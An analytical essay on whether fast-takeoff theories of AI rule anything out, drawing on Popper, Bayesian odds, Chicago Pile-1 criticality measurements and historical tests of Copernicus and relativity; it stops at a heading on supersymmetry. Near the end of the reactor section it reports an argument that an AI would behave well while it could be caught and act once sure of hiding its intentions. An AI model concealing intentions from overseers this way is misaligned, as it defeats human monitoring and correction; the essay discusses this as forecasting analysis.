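# The charge that fast-takeoff theories of AI rule nothing out in advance

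## What the charge says and how a theory loses credit for allowing everything

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to having abilities far beyond any human's. On the fast view, this takes between days and about two years, and AI changes the world fairly little before it begins. On the slow view, AI has already transformed the economy by the time it far exceeds people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and a leading advocate of the slow view, complained in 2023 that fast takeoff "practically just says 'anything goes' until right at the end". For example, fast takeoff is compatible with AI products earning a billion dollars a year or a tenth of that. Christiano thought that such a theory should lose credence as the slow view's predictions come true, and that its defenders were not admitting the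 loss.

Both sides start from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part of the work of making better AI, which then does a larger part. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Suppose Codex does 1 per cent of the work of creating the next model. A later system might do 2, 5 or 50 per cent. AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work) could do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies. If the share rises gradually, progress speeds up gradually and takeoff is slow. Advocates of a fast takeoff expect something more like criticality in a nuclear reactor, the point at which each neutron leads on average to one more and the chain reaction sustains itself. A reaction below that point dies out, while one above it grows. Likewise, they expect AI that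 falls slightly short of sustaining its own improvement to have a limited effect, and slightly better AI to soon surpass its makers.

Christiano wrote in the same exchange that most people in the AI safety community expect explosively fast growth eventually, so the argument is about how much AI does beforehand. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He has also proposed a test that counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

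By that test, fast takeoff is technically falsifiable. Four years of economic growth at about 19 per cent a year, with no one-year doubling yet, would contradict it. But the world economy grows at about 3 per cent a year, and Christiano's complaint is about the range between 3 and 19 per cent, where a great deal could happen to AI without contradicting anyone.

### Popper's criterion, and why it does not lower a prior

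The demand that a theory should rule things out owes most to the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, a lecture about his own early work, Popper (1957) recalled that his friends in Vienna in 1919 admired the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because they seemed to explain everything. Popper described to Adler a case that did not seem particularly Adlerian to him. Adler attributed it to feelings of inferiority without having seen the child, and said he knew this from his experience of a thousand such cases. Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as one more. Popper also imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both by saying that the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt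 a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that would have counted against the theory.

Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would seem slightly out of place, which no one without the theory would have expected. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse. If the photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if the prediction could have failed, and that a good theory rules things out: "The more a theory forbids, the better it is." People who want real support for a theory must also agree beforehand which observations would refute it. Otherwise they can always reinterpret the theory after the fact, which rescues it but weakens its scientific standing.

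Popper's falsifiability criterion sounds like Christiano's complaint, and critics of fast takeoff often borrow its vocabulary. But Popper used it to separate scientific statements from others. He said that it did not address "a problem of truth or acceptability", and he thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly. Some philosophers reject the criterion even for that purpose. John Norton, in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, calls it the wrong criterion because good science differs from bad in how strongly the evidence supports it.

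Popper's view of probability makes the borrowing odder still. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he held that a theory's probability falls as its informative content rises, and that science should prefer the improbable theory because it is the easier one to test. His illustration was the orbits of the planets. "All planets move in circles" is a bolder claim than "all planets move in ellipses", since a circle is one kind of ellipse. Anything that refutes the claim about ellipses also refutes the claim about circles, and the claim about circles can fail in further ways. So it forbids more, and it is less likely to be true. (The planets, as it happens, move very nearly in ellipses.)

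A line of arithmetic lies behind this. If claim A entails claim B, then B holds wherever A holds, and perhaps elsewhere too:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

The last term cannot be negative, so B cannot be less probable than A. Now take the bare claim that AI will one day cross a threshold and far surpass people within two years. Add to it a forecast that AI companies will earn less than $10 billion a year until then. The longer claim is the one that Popper would rather have, because it exposes itself to refutation. It is also the less probable of the two, or at best equally probable. Someone who says "your theory allows too much, so it deserves a lower prior" therefore has Popper backwards. (The *prior* is the probability that someone gives a theory before looking at the evidence in question.)

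The arithmetic shows that allowing many outcomes does not by itself count against a theory's truth. If fast takeoff should lose credence, there must be another reason. The arithmetic does not show that fast takeoff is more probable than slow takeoff, because it applies only where one claim entails the other, and fast and slow takeoff exclude each other.

### What a permissive theory loses

The obvious place to look is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts the main idea in terms of rivalry: evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. For two theories A and B and a piece of evidence E,

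P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The first ratio on the right compares the priors. The second, called the Bayes factor, compares the *likelihoods*, the probabilities that each theory gives to what people observed. According to Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*, the Bayes factor measures how much better one theory predicted the evidence than the other, and it is also the factor by which the odds between them should change.

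Suppose a quantity has ten possible outcomes. A permissive theory gives each a probability of 0.1. Its rival gives the fourth outcome 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. If the fourth outcome occurs, it doesn't contradict the permissive theory, but the Bayes factor is 0.9 / 0.1, so the odds move ninefold towards the rival. Someone who began at even odds should now give the permissive theory a probability of 10 per cent.

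A permissive theory loses credit because the probabilities it gives to the ten outcomes must add up to one, so covering every outcome leaves little for any of them. There is no separate penalty for vagueness. The theory can also gain credit: if the seventh outcome occurs, the permissive theory gave it 0.1 and the rival 0.011, so the odds move ninefold towards the permissive theory. In general, a permissive theory loses ground to rivals that make risky predictions and turn out right, gains on those that turn out wrong, and does neither against a rival as permissive as itself. Critics of fast takeoff tend to mention only the losses.

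Three successes that each shift the odds ninefold against the permissive theory would together shift them by a factor of 729, enough to nearly rule it out, but only if the successes are independent under each theory. An industry that earned $5 billion last year was likely to earn at least that much this year, whichever theory of takeoff is true. A critic who counts each year's revenue as a separate ninefold success is therefore counting much the same evidence several times.

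### What a silent theory loses

So far the permissive theory has made a definite forecast, giving every outcome a probability of 0.1. Some theories make no forecast on a given question. A theory of the tides implies nothing about the price of bread, not even that all possible prices are equally likely. Anyone who believes the theory and wants to predict the price of bread will use other beliefs, such as those about harvests and wages.

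Suppose two forecasters, one expecting a fast takeoff and the other a slow one, agree about what current AI systems can do and how large the markets for translation, programming and office work are. They therefore both give a probability of 0.9 to AI revenue passing a certain figure next year. If revenue passes that figure, the Bayes factor is 0.9/0.9, or 1. Daniël Lakens's textbook chapter *Bayesian statistics* explains that a Bayes factor of 1 leaves belief in each model unchanged. The result doesn't count against fast takeoff, because both forecasters based their prediction on beliefs they shared.

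A critic who makes this charge therefore has to show that fast-takeoff theories allow any outcome, not just that they make no prediction on some questions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, responded along these lines to Christiano's 2023 calculation about AI revenue.

Even if a theory gives no probability for an outcome, that outcome can still count against it. Suppose that fast and slow takeoff are the only possibilities and that a forecaster thinks them equally likely. Her overall probability for high revenue is then the average of her probabilities for it under each. If she puts it at 0.9 given slow takeoff and at 0.7 overall, she is committed to 0.5 given fast takeoff, even if she has never thought about it. When high revenue arrives, the odds should shift towards slow takeoff by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and her credence in fast takeoff should fall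 from 50 per cent to about 36.

If one of two exhaustive alternatives makes an observation more likely than it would otherwise be, the other must make it less likely. So a defender of fast takeoff can claim that the theory makes no prediction about revenue only by denying that slow takeoff predicts high revenue any better than ordinary knowledge of the market does. That denial is quite plausible for a billion dollars of revenue and much less plausible for ten trillion. The constraint is looser if there is a third possibility, such as AI that never takes off at all. Fast takeoff could then leave the overall forecast unchanged, and high revenue would make it slightly less credible relative to slow takeoff and slightly more credible relative to the third view.

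### Three complaints under one name

People who say that fast takeoff rules nothing out may mean any of three things: that the theory loses credit as its rivals' predictions come true, that nobody can be justified in being highly confident in it, or that its prior probability should have been low. These complaints call for different evidence and support reducing confidence in the theory by different amounts.

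Lost ground is the complaint that the ninefold example illustrates, and it is the one that Christiano pressed. It also brings with it a rule about honest bookkeeping. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry in the reference pages of the online forum LessWrong, sets out the rule: before looking, a person's expected belief after looking must equal the belief held now. In symbols, for a hypothesis H,

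P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

If seeing evidence E would raise confidence in hypothesis H, then failing to see E must lower it. The two changes can differ in size, because a small chance of strong evidence in one direction balances a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

A theory about a sudden event usually loses credit gradually as time passes without the event. Suppose one theory predicts an abrupt jump in AI capabilities within ten years, with each year equally likely, while a rival predicts no jump in that time, and the two start at even odds. A jump in the first year would refute the rival, but its overall probability is only 5 per cent. A quiet first year, which has a probability of 95 per cent, lowers the first theory from 50 per cent to about 47. After five quiet years it stands at 33 per cent, and after nine at 9 per cent. A believer who is still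 at 50 per cent in the ninth year has made a mistake, even though no single year refuted the theory. Leaving the date open makes the yearly loss smaller, but if the jump does come, most of the credit goes to whoever named the year.

Someone might treat each impressive AI product as a sign that the threshold is near, and each disappointing one as a sign that nothing below the threshold amounts to much. Either reading may be reasonable by itself, but under the rule they cannot both raise confidence in fast takeoff. The essay that named the rule gives the example of Friedrich Spee, a confessor to accused witches, who noticed that the court took whatever the accused said or did as proof of guilt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of fast takeoff, wrote the essay, so the standard did not originate with the theory's critics.

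Another complaint is that people are more confident in the theory than they are entitled to be, whether or not it is true. Popper allowed that an untestable idea may be important and may later become testable, but he denied that empirical evidence could support it in the meantime. *Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* (2019) gives an example from physics, the Georgi-Glashow SU(5) model, which was an attempt to unify the forces that act between elementary particles. The model built closely on some of the best physical theories available, it was mathematically elegant, a large share of theorists favoured it, and it had no equally appealing competitor. Someone who reasoned from theoretical arguments alone should have been almost certain of it. But the model implied that protons decay, and when experimenters looked for the decay, they did not find it. The model was wrong.

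One failure shows that a theory can have nearly every virtue except a passed test and still be false, though a case picked because it failed cannot show how often good theoretical arguments mislead. This is a reason to be wary of anyone who gives fast takeoff a 95 per cent chance because of arguments about feedback. It does not justify lowering the chance to 5 per cent, since being 95 per cent sure that takeoff will be slow needs justification too. Christiano's one chance in three looks sensible in this respect.

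The remaining complaint is that an untestable theory should start with a small prior, because anyone can make up a hundred such theories in an afternoon and nothing will ever rule them out. A small prior matters a good deal because it multiplies the effect of all later evidence. Lakens gives the example of unicorns, where a large Bayes factor in their favour may still leave a sensible person unconvinced.

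The physicist Lee Smolin takes the strictest position on how small the prior should be. In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* he writes that scientists have "an ethical imperative to consider only falsifiable theories". He was criticizing theories of the multiverse, a collection of other universes that we cannot observe. Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, takes the opposite view, arguing that physicists should judge these theories as they judge any other, by how well they explain what we see, by Bayesian inference and by empirical success.

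Carroll's approach is the better one for takeoff. Refusing to consider a theory in effect gives it a prior of zero, which no Bayes factor can raise, so someone who refused to consider fast takeoff could not come to believe in it even while it was happening. That may be tolerable for theories about universes with which we have no causal contact, but it is a poor policy for an event that would be very hard to miss if it came.

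*When is unfalsifiable implies false incorrect*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2024, took up the weaker and more common inference from "unfalsifiable" to "probably false". It asked for theories that we now know to be true but that people in some other setting could not have tested. Its stated motive was the debate about catastrophic risk from AI. The best example in the original post was Newton's theory of gravity, as it would look to people who had spent their whole lives in a bunker. They would see things fall but never see two objects attract each other, and Newton's theory would seem to them stranger and more complicated than "things fall". Another participant suggested a civilisation about 100 billion years from now, when every galaxy outside our local group will have passed out of view. Its astronomers could not check that billions of other galaxies had ever existed.

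These cases show that a true theory can be untestable for the people considering it. They are a weaker reply to the argument that untestable theories are easy to invent. For each Newton in a bunker there may be a thousand cranks in bunkers, and a list of theories chosen because they are true can't show what share of untestable theories are true. The post listed a claim from its own subject as a partial example, that pursuing almost any goal hard enough leads to human extinction, and acknowledged that the first problem with this example is that we do not know whether it is true.

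An unfalsifiable claim can have a falsifiable denial. No number of quiet years refutes "a great earthquake will strike this city some day", but a single great earthquake refutes "none ever will". One participant assumed otherwise, objecting that if a claim is unfalsifiable then so is its denial, and that the same fact can hardly count against both. The objection is still partly right, because any probability we take from a theory goes to its denial, and we need some reason to think the denial deserves it. If all we know about a theory is that it is untestable, the ease of inventing untestable theories gives us such a reason. But we know more than that about fast takeoff. There is an argument for it, from the feedback between AI and AI research, and its prior probability should depend mostly on how good that argument is.

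The most useful distinction to come out of the discussion was between what nobody could ever test and what nobody can test yet. The bunker shows how easily we confuse the two. Another participant pointed out that the people inside could have measured the attraction between heavy objects with the apparatus Henry Cavendish used in the 1790s. They lacked the hypothesis, and perhaps the equipment. Fast takeoff is in the second group, because time will show whether it is true. For such a theory, much depends on whether the approach to the threshold leaves measurable traces. A footnote in the 2024 post gives an example of this type, the claim that humans can harness nuclear energy. Nobody could have tested it in 1700. By the early 1940s physicists could, and they were taking measurements that bore on it before any reactor had sustained a chain reaction.

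## The first nuclear reactor: a threshold that could be measured from below

Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, was a stack of graphite bricks and lumps of uranium that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. It went critical on 2 December 1942. Since 2008, Yudkowsky has used it to explain how something can have little effect for a long time and then an enormous effect after one small further step. The pile also bears on the charge that fast-takeoff theories rule nothing out, because Fermi knew days beforehand where the threshold was, even though the pile produced almost no power before reaching it.

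### Yudkowsky's analogy

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) opens with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano had written that before we have incredibly powerful AI, we will have AI that is merely very powerful. Yudkowsky replied that such statements are often true, but not in the way people picture. He gave the example that there was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, "one hour earlier." He added that people had experimented with nuclear systems before then, but had got little net power from them.

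Christiano had also argued that AI mediocre at improving itself will come before AI great at it. Yudkowsky objected that even simple models of feedback don't behave so smoothly, since a pile's output is vastly higher at a multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999. Both replies are objections to the inference from "a slightly worse AI will come first" to "that AI will have a slightly smaller effect". Yudkowsky thinks the premise is nearly always true but the conclusion is often false.

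### How neutrons multiply below the threshold

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape the pile, and some disappear into the graphite, the impurities or the uranium without splitting anything. The rest split more atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of next-generation neutrons that each neutron produces. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official report on the bomb project, gives the example of 100 neutrons that lead to 105 new ones, which makes k 1.05, above the critical value of 1. If they lead to only 99, k is 0.99, just below it.

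A pile with k below 1 still contains neutrons, because a few uranium atoms are always splitting spontaneously. Each neutron from this source produces on average k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. Counting the original neutron, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

| k | Neutrons per source neutron, 1/(1 − k) | Inverse, 1 − k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
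| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight neutrons for each one from the source. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, a far smaller change, adds 900. At k = 1 the sum has no limit, and above 1 each generation is larger than the last, so the reaction grows until something stops it. This is the gap Yudkowsky had in mind.

As k rises towards criticality, the neutron count stays low over most of the range and then shoots up, but its inverse falls in a straight line and reaches zero exactly at criticality. A physicist who plots the inverse can therefore extend the line to find out where the reactor will become critical.

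### What Fermi's group measured

At first nobody knew whether k could exceed 1. In the autumn of 1941 Fermi reported a value of about 0.87. According to Smyth, everyone agreed that purer materials would raise it, but no one could be certain that it would pass 1, and if it didn't, "the chain reaction would never be more than a dream". With better uranium oxide, k reached about 0.98 by May 1942 and 1.007 in July, five months before any pile went critical.

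These values were for an imaginary pile of infinite size, from which no neutrons could escape. Fermi's group worked them out from real piles that were much too small to sustain a reaction. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) puts the number of these test piles at thirty. In a typical experiment, the physicists put a radium-beryllium neutron source near the bottom of a column of graphite and uranium and counted neutrons at several heights. The count fell off exponentially with height, but it fell more slowly if fission was replacing more of the lost neutrons. Fermi's own report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), includes the calculation, which comes to

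k ≈ 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

Here a is the effective width of the column, b is the height over which the count falls to about 37 per cent of its value, and L measures how far neutrons typically travel before something absorbs them. In a column 257 centimetres wide, a k of exactly 1 would make b about 58 centimetres. The group measured 62.7 centimetres with one brand of graphite and 64.5 with a less absorbent one, which gave k values of 1.032 and 1.039. The column could not sustain a reaction itself, but measuring b showed whether a larger one could. If b had been a few centimetres shorter than 58, no pile of those materials, however large, would have gone critical.

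The group built the full pile in October and November 1942, in layers about four inches thick. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and each morning they measured its activity. The count rose from 42 a minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54.

The neutron count rises as a pile grows, even if the pile will never go critical, because a larger pile contains more uranium and loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface. Fermi's theory implied that if k for an infinite pile were exactly 1, the count at the centre would grow with the square of the radius. To correct for size, he therefore divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count. This ratio would stay constant as the pile grew if k for an infinite pile were exactly 1, but would fall to zero at the critical layer if it were greater than 1.

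The table gives some of Fermi's measurements. For each row, the last column shows where a straight line through that measurement and the one above it would reach zero.

| Layer | Counts per minute | Radius squared ÷ count | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

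Between layers 15 and 54, the square of the radius grew about sevenfold and the count nearly three-hundredfold. The ratio of the squared radius to the count did not fall in a perfectly straight line, so a simple extrapolation from layer 29 would have put the critical point about seven layers too early. This error was on the safe side, and it shrank as the pile grew. Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56, and the group stopped at layer 57. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, he could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days before the demonstration.

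The design estimates had been less accurate. The pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimate required, partly because the small test piles had led the group to underestimate k slightly. The group discovered the error through measurements during construction, before it could do any harm.

On 2 December the physicist George Weil pulled the last control rod out in steps. After the first step, Fermi pointed to the place on the graph where the trace would level off, and he was right. He continued to predict the instruments' movements correctly through the morning. At 3.20 p.m. Weil pulled the rod out another six inches, and the trace levelled off again. Five minutes later he pulled it out another foot, and Fermi said that this time the trace would keep climbing, which it did. Yudkowsky's "one hour earlier" therefore overstates the interval, since the pile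 had been below criticality only minutes before, but the group had been measuring k for more than a year.

### Almost no power, but a prediction that could fail

Yudkowsky is right that the pile was useless as a source of power before the threshold. Fermi's report gives a formula for converting foil counts into power, which puts the pile's output at layer 54 at about three thousandths of a watt. Someone who judged the prospects of nuclear energy by the electricity it had generated would have seen nothing of interest in 1941 or November 1942. Even on 2 December the group let the critical pile reach only about half a watt. Ten days later they took it to about 200 watts and stopped there because of the radiation.

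But the physicists' theory made a risky prediction about neutrons before the threshold, and they checked it every morning. If the ratio had stayed at 390 as they added layers, they would have had to conclude that the materials could not sustain a chain reaction at any size. Instead it fell to 9.5, as someone who expected a reactor would have predicted, but not someone who thought k could not exceed 1. The theory gave no reason to expect useful power from a small pile, so the lack of it did not count against the physicists.

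The same could be true of AI. A critic who asks fast-takeoff theorists to forecast revenue may be asking for something like the pile's power output, about which a threshold theory can reasonably predict little. But if the theorists want to use the pile in their defence, they need a measurement that, like the neutron count, shows the threshold getting closer.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), his earliest detailed account of the pile, Yudkowsky reports Fermi's calculation that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. He adds that students in Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had simply assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56. This is a good argument against assuming that small changes always have small effects. The account also shows that Fermi had a quantitative theory and used it to predict which layer mattered.

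Readers noticed this at the time. One commented that Fermi had made a precise prediction from a powerful model, while Yudkowsky was more like someone warning that an unforeseen event might upset the calculation. A more sympathetic reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a mathematical or physical model to quantify his predictions.

Yudkowsky had conceded part of this in the essay. He did not expect self-improving AI to grow at a calculable rate, because a pile repeats the same process, whereas a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He suggested taking a broad view and asking what the AI's average multiplication factor is. That is a good question, but the essay offers no way to measure the factor.

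*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), from the online supplement to the book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, makes the larger concession that we are nowhere near being able to model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. Its main lesson is that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the pile, and that nobody understands AI that well. It imagines a world without Fermi in which one scientist warns that stacking more bricks could be lethal, while another sees no need to worry until the experts agree on where the danger begins.

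The first scientist has the better argument, since not knowing where a threshold lies is a poor reason for moving towards it. But even this scientist has evidence from below the threshold. The bricks' power jumps when people bring them together, which suggests a self-reinforcing process. Without an observation like this, not knowing where a threshold lies would be no evidence either way about whether one exists.

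Crossing a threshold also doesn't determine how fast growth will be afterwards. With every neutron-absorbing strip removed, the pile's k was about 1.0006 and its output doubled roughly once a minute. It grew that slowly because about 1 per cent of the neutrons from fission come out late, some by as much as a minute. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* says that if k had been about 0.65 per cent higher, the reaction would no longer have needed the late neutrons and would have run out of control. So two piles can both be above the threshold and grow at very different speeds, depending on how long a generation takes. Likewise, an argument that AI will cross a threshold of self-improvement doesn't imply a takeoff of days, or even of two years, without a further premise about how long each round of improvement takes.

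### Thresholds that give no warning

Another sign that the pile was near criticality was that it responded more and more slowly. Fermi found a response time of about four hours with a control rod one centimetre from the critical position, compared with about two minutes when the last strip was fully out. Researchers have looked for the same slowing in lakes, climates and other systems that they cannot model nearly as well as Fermi modelled his pile.

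In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed research showing that many systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Successive measurements then resemble each other more closely, and the fluctuations often grow larger. An observer could in principle detect these changes in a long enough record without knowing exactly what causes them. If every abrupt change gave such signs, someone might be able to see an AI threshold coming without a theory like Fermi's.

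Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed why we can't count on a warning before every transition. A ball can escape from a bowl because the bowl gradually flattens, in which case the ball rolls back more slowly after each nudge. It can also escape from a deep, unchanged bowl because of one unusually hard kick. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they argued that transitions of the second kind, which happen by chance in an otherwise stable system, do not give the usual warning. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012) identified a problem with the evidence for such warnings. Researchers often test the signals on historical records chosen because a collapse occurred. In simulations, Boettiger and Hastings found that this selection can make purely chance collapses appear to have given warning.

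A threshold can be detected from below only if something measurable changes steadily as the system approaches it, and does so early enough to be useful. Observers also need to know what the measurements would look like if no threshold were coming, as Fermi did when he corrected his counts for the size of the pile. And whatever pushes the system across the threshold has to act gradually enough for them to take measurements along the way.

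Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt that a threshold in AI could be measured from below in the same way. In his exchange with Christiano, he imagines a company that gets an exciting result and then uses ten times as much computing power. That would be like adding a dozen layers to the pile overnight. Fermi could have foreseen the danger of even that jump if he had plotted his counts first, because the line at layer 45 already pointed to trouble around layer 53, but a company with no curve to extend would have no such warning.

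His other reason has no counterpart in physics, because neutrons don't behave differently when someone is counting them. He argues that an AI able to hide only 95 per cent of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious for fear of being caught, while one certain of hiding everything would act. If so, an AI's good behaviour below the threshold would not be evidence that it is safe.

If Yudkowsky is right about this, an AI threshold could exist without being visible to anyone watching what the AI does. Fast-takeoff theorists would then not have to predict warning signs in its behaviour, but they would still have to say how the feedback between AI and AI research, their closest equivalent to k, should grow. If they cannot measure that feedback either, they cannot justify being as confident as Fermi was when he told Weil to pull the rod out another foot.

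## Theories that waited decades or centuries for a decisive test

Defenders of fast takeoff can reply that many true theories made few predictions that anyone could check for decades or centuries. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun, and astronomers first measured the resulting shift in a star's position in 1838. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists detected one in 2015. After more than forty years, nobody knows whether supersymmetry, a theory of elementary particles, is true.

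### The missing parallax

If the Earth goes round the Sun, we see the stars from a slightly different place each night, so over a year the nearer stars should seem to move back and forth against the more distant ones. A star's *parallax* is half of this yearly swing. The distance from the Earth to the Sun is one astronomical unit (AU), and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. For small angles,

distance in AU ≈ 206,265 / parallax in arcseconds

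Copernicus knew that nobody had seen any such shift, and he took its absence as proof that the stars were immensely far away. Tycho Brahe, the leading astronomer of the late sixteenth century, could fix a star's position to within about 60 arcseconds, and he found no shift either. Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, calculates that a yearly swing just too small for Tycho to notice would put the stars almost 7,000 AU away, over 700 times as far as Saturn. If the Earth stood still, they could lie just beyond Saturn, at about 12.5 AU.

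The extra distance created a new problem. Bright stars looked to Tycho like small discs, about a fifteenth as wide as the Moon. Such a star would be slightly smaller than the Sun if it were 12.5 AU away, but at 7,000 AU it would be hundreds of times wider than the Sun and about twice as wide as the Earth's orbit. Tycho thought this absurd. Christoph Rothmann, a German follower of Copernicus, answered that no star was too large for an infinite God to make. In 1651 the astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli complained that even if nobody could refute this answer, it "cannot satisfy the more prudent men".

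Riccioli was in effect complaining that the appeal to God's power was unfalsifiable, and he had a point, since it could account for stars of any size. Galileo answered instead that stars look much smaller through a telescope. According to *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012), this failed because the telescope also made astronomers more sensitive to parallax, by a similar factor. They still saw none, so the stars had to be even farther away, and just as large as before. Jeremiah Horrocks had a better answer. He watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades and saw each star vanish suddenly, whereas a wide disc would have vanished gradually. By the early eighteenth century, some astronomers had accepted that the stars' apparent discs were an optical illusion.

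Friedrich Bessel measured a parallax in 1838. He chose 61 Cygni, a double star that moves unusually fast across the sky and was therefore probably close. The main lens of his telescope was cut in half, and he measured the angle between two stars by sliding the halves until their images coincided. Over a year he measured 61 Cygni about a hundred times against each of two fainter stars. Reid and Menten (2020), in *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*, give his result as 0.314 ± 0.020 arcseconds. The Gaia space telescope has since measured 0.286, and Reid and Menten attribute the difference to the effect of temperature on Bessel's instrument. *Astronomical distance scales in the Gaia era* (2019) converts his figure to 10.3 light-years, or roughly 650,000 AU. The star was nearly a hundred times farther away than the minimum that Tycho's observations had implied.

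So after a failed test, the Copernicans revised their prediction to one that nobody could yet check, and they were right. But astronomers believed them before Bessel measured stellar parallax in 1838. According to *The History of Astrometry* (2012), Newton had removed any remaining doubt about the Earth's motion long before then. An astronomer in 1600 did not have Newton's theory, and should have counted the missing parallax against Copernicus to the extent that he had expected to see it.

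### General relativity before gravitational waves

Einstein predicted in 1916 that accelerating masses produce gravitational waves, which are ripples in space. Physicists first detected one 99 years later, on 14 September 2015. It changed the lengths of their detectors' four-kilometre arms by about one part in 10²¹, or a few billionths of a billionth of a metre. General relativity, the theory behind the prediction, had passed its first test before Einstein predicted the waves.

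Mercury's orbit was the decisive test of Newton's theory of gravity. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 574 arcseconds a century. In Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of these, leaving 43 unexplained. In 1915 Einstein calculated the extra shift from general relativity and got 43, with no adjustable quantity he could have tuned to fit.

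The next test was the bending of starlight, the prediction that Popper admired. General relativity implied that light grazing the Sun would be deflected by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the 0.87 calculated from Newton's theory. British astronomers photographed the eclipse of 1919 from two sites and reported deflections of 1.61 and 1.98 arcseconds. They discounted a third set of photographs, which was out of focus and gave about 0.93. Later and far more precise measurements have agreed with Einstein, so their choice looks less debatable now than it did then.

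Astronomers had indirect evidence of gravitational waves before 2015. They found a pair of neutron stars in 1974, and within a decade they had shown that the two were spiralling together at the rate expected if gravitational waves were carrying their energy away. The theory also implied how weak the waves would be when they reached Earth, so physicists knew that their earlier instruments would probably miss them.

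General relativity is therefore a poor precedent for trusting a theory that has passed no tests. One of its predictions could wait a century for a test because others had already given physicists reason to trust the theory. Anyone who cites it in defense of an untested theory needs a comparable success to point to, such as general relativity's explanation of the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

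### Lakatos on adjusting a theory

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell a reasonable adjustment from an evasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought scientists are often right to keep theories that Popper's rules would have them abandon. One of his examples was the Copernican theory, which the missing parallax had apparently refuted from the start. He proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories share a hard core of central claims, surrounded by auxiliary assumptions that scientists can change when a prediction fails. For the Copernicans, the Earth's motion belonged to the core, and the distance of the stars was an auxiliary assumption.

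Lakatos called a research programme *progressive* if each new version predicts something that neither earlier versions nor rival programmes predicted, and if some of these predictions come true. He called it *degenerating* if new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions fail. His stock example of degeneration was Marxism, whose defenders, he said, explained every failure after it happened.

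Adjustments that protect a theory can look alike beforehand, whether they turn out to be right or wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, astronomers blamed an unknown planet, calculated where it should be, and in 1846 found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they again blamed an unknown planet and looked for it closer to the Sun. They named it Vulcan, but it did not exist. Both adjustments protected Newton's theory, but each also predicted a planet that astronomers could look for, so each could have turned out to be wrong.

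Placing the stars farther away was a less risky adjustment. By itself, it implied that astronomers would see no parallax until their instruments improved, and until then the theory that the Earth stood still implied the same. The adjustment became much better once someone added that the stars' discs were illusory because, unlike Rothmann's appeal to God, this claim had consequences that an observer could check by watching the Moon.

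### Supersymmetry and the Large Hadron Collider

We know how the tests of Copernicus's and Einstein's theories turned out. Supersymmetry is a harder case because we have to judge the adjustments made to it without knowing whether it is true.

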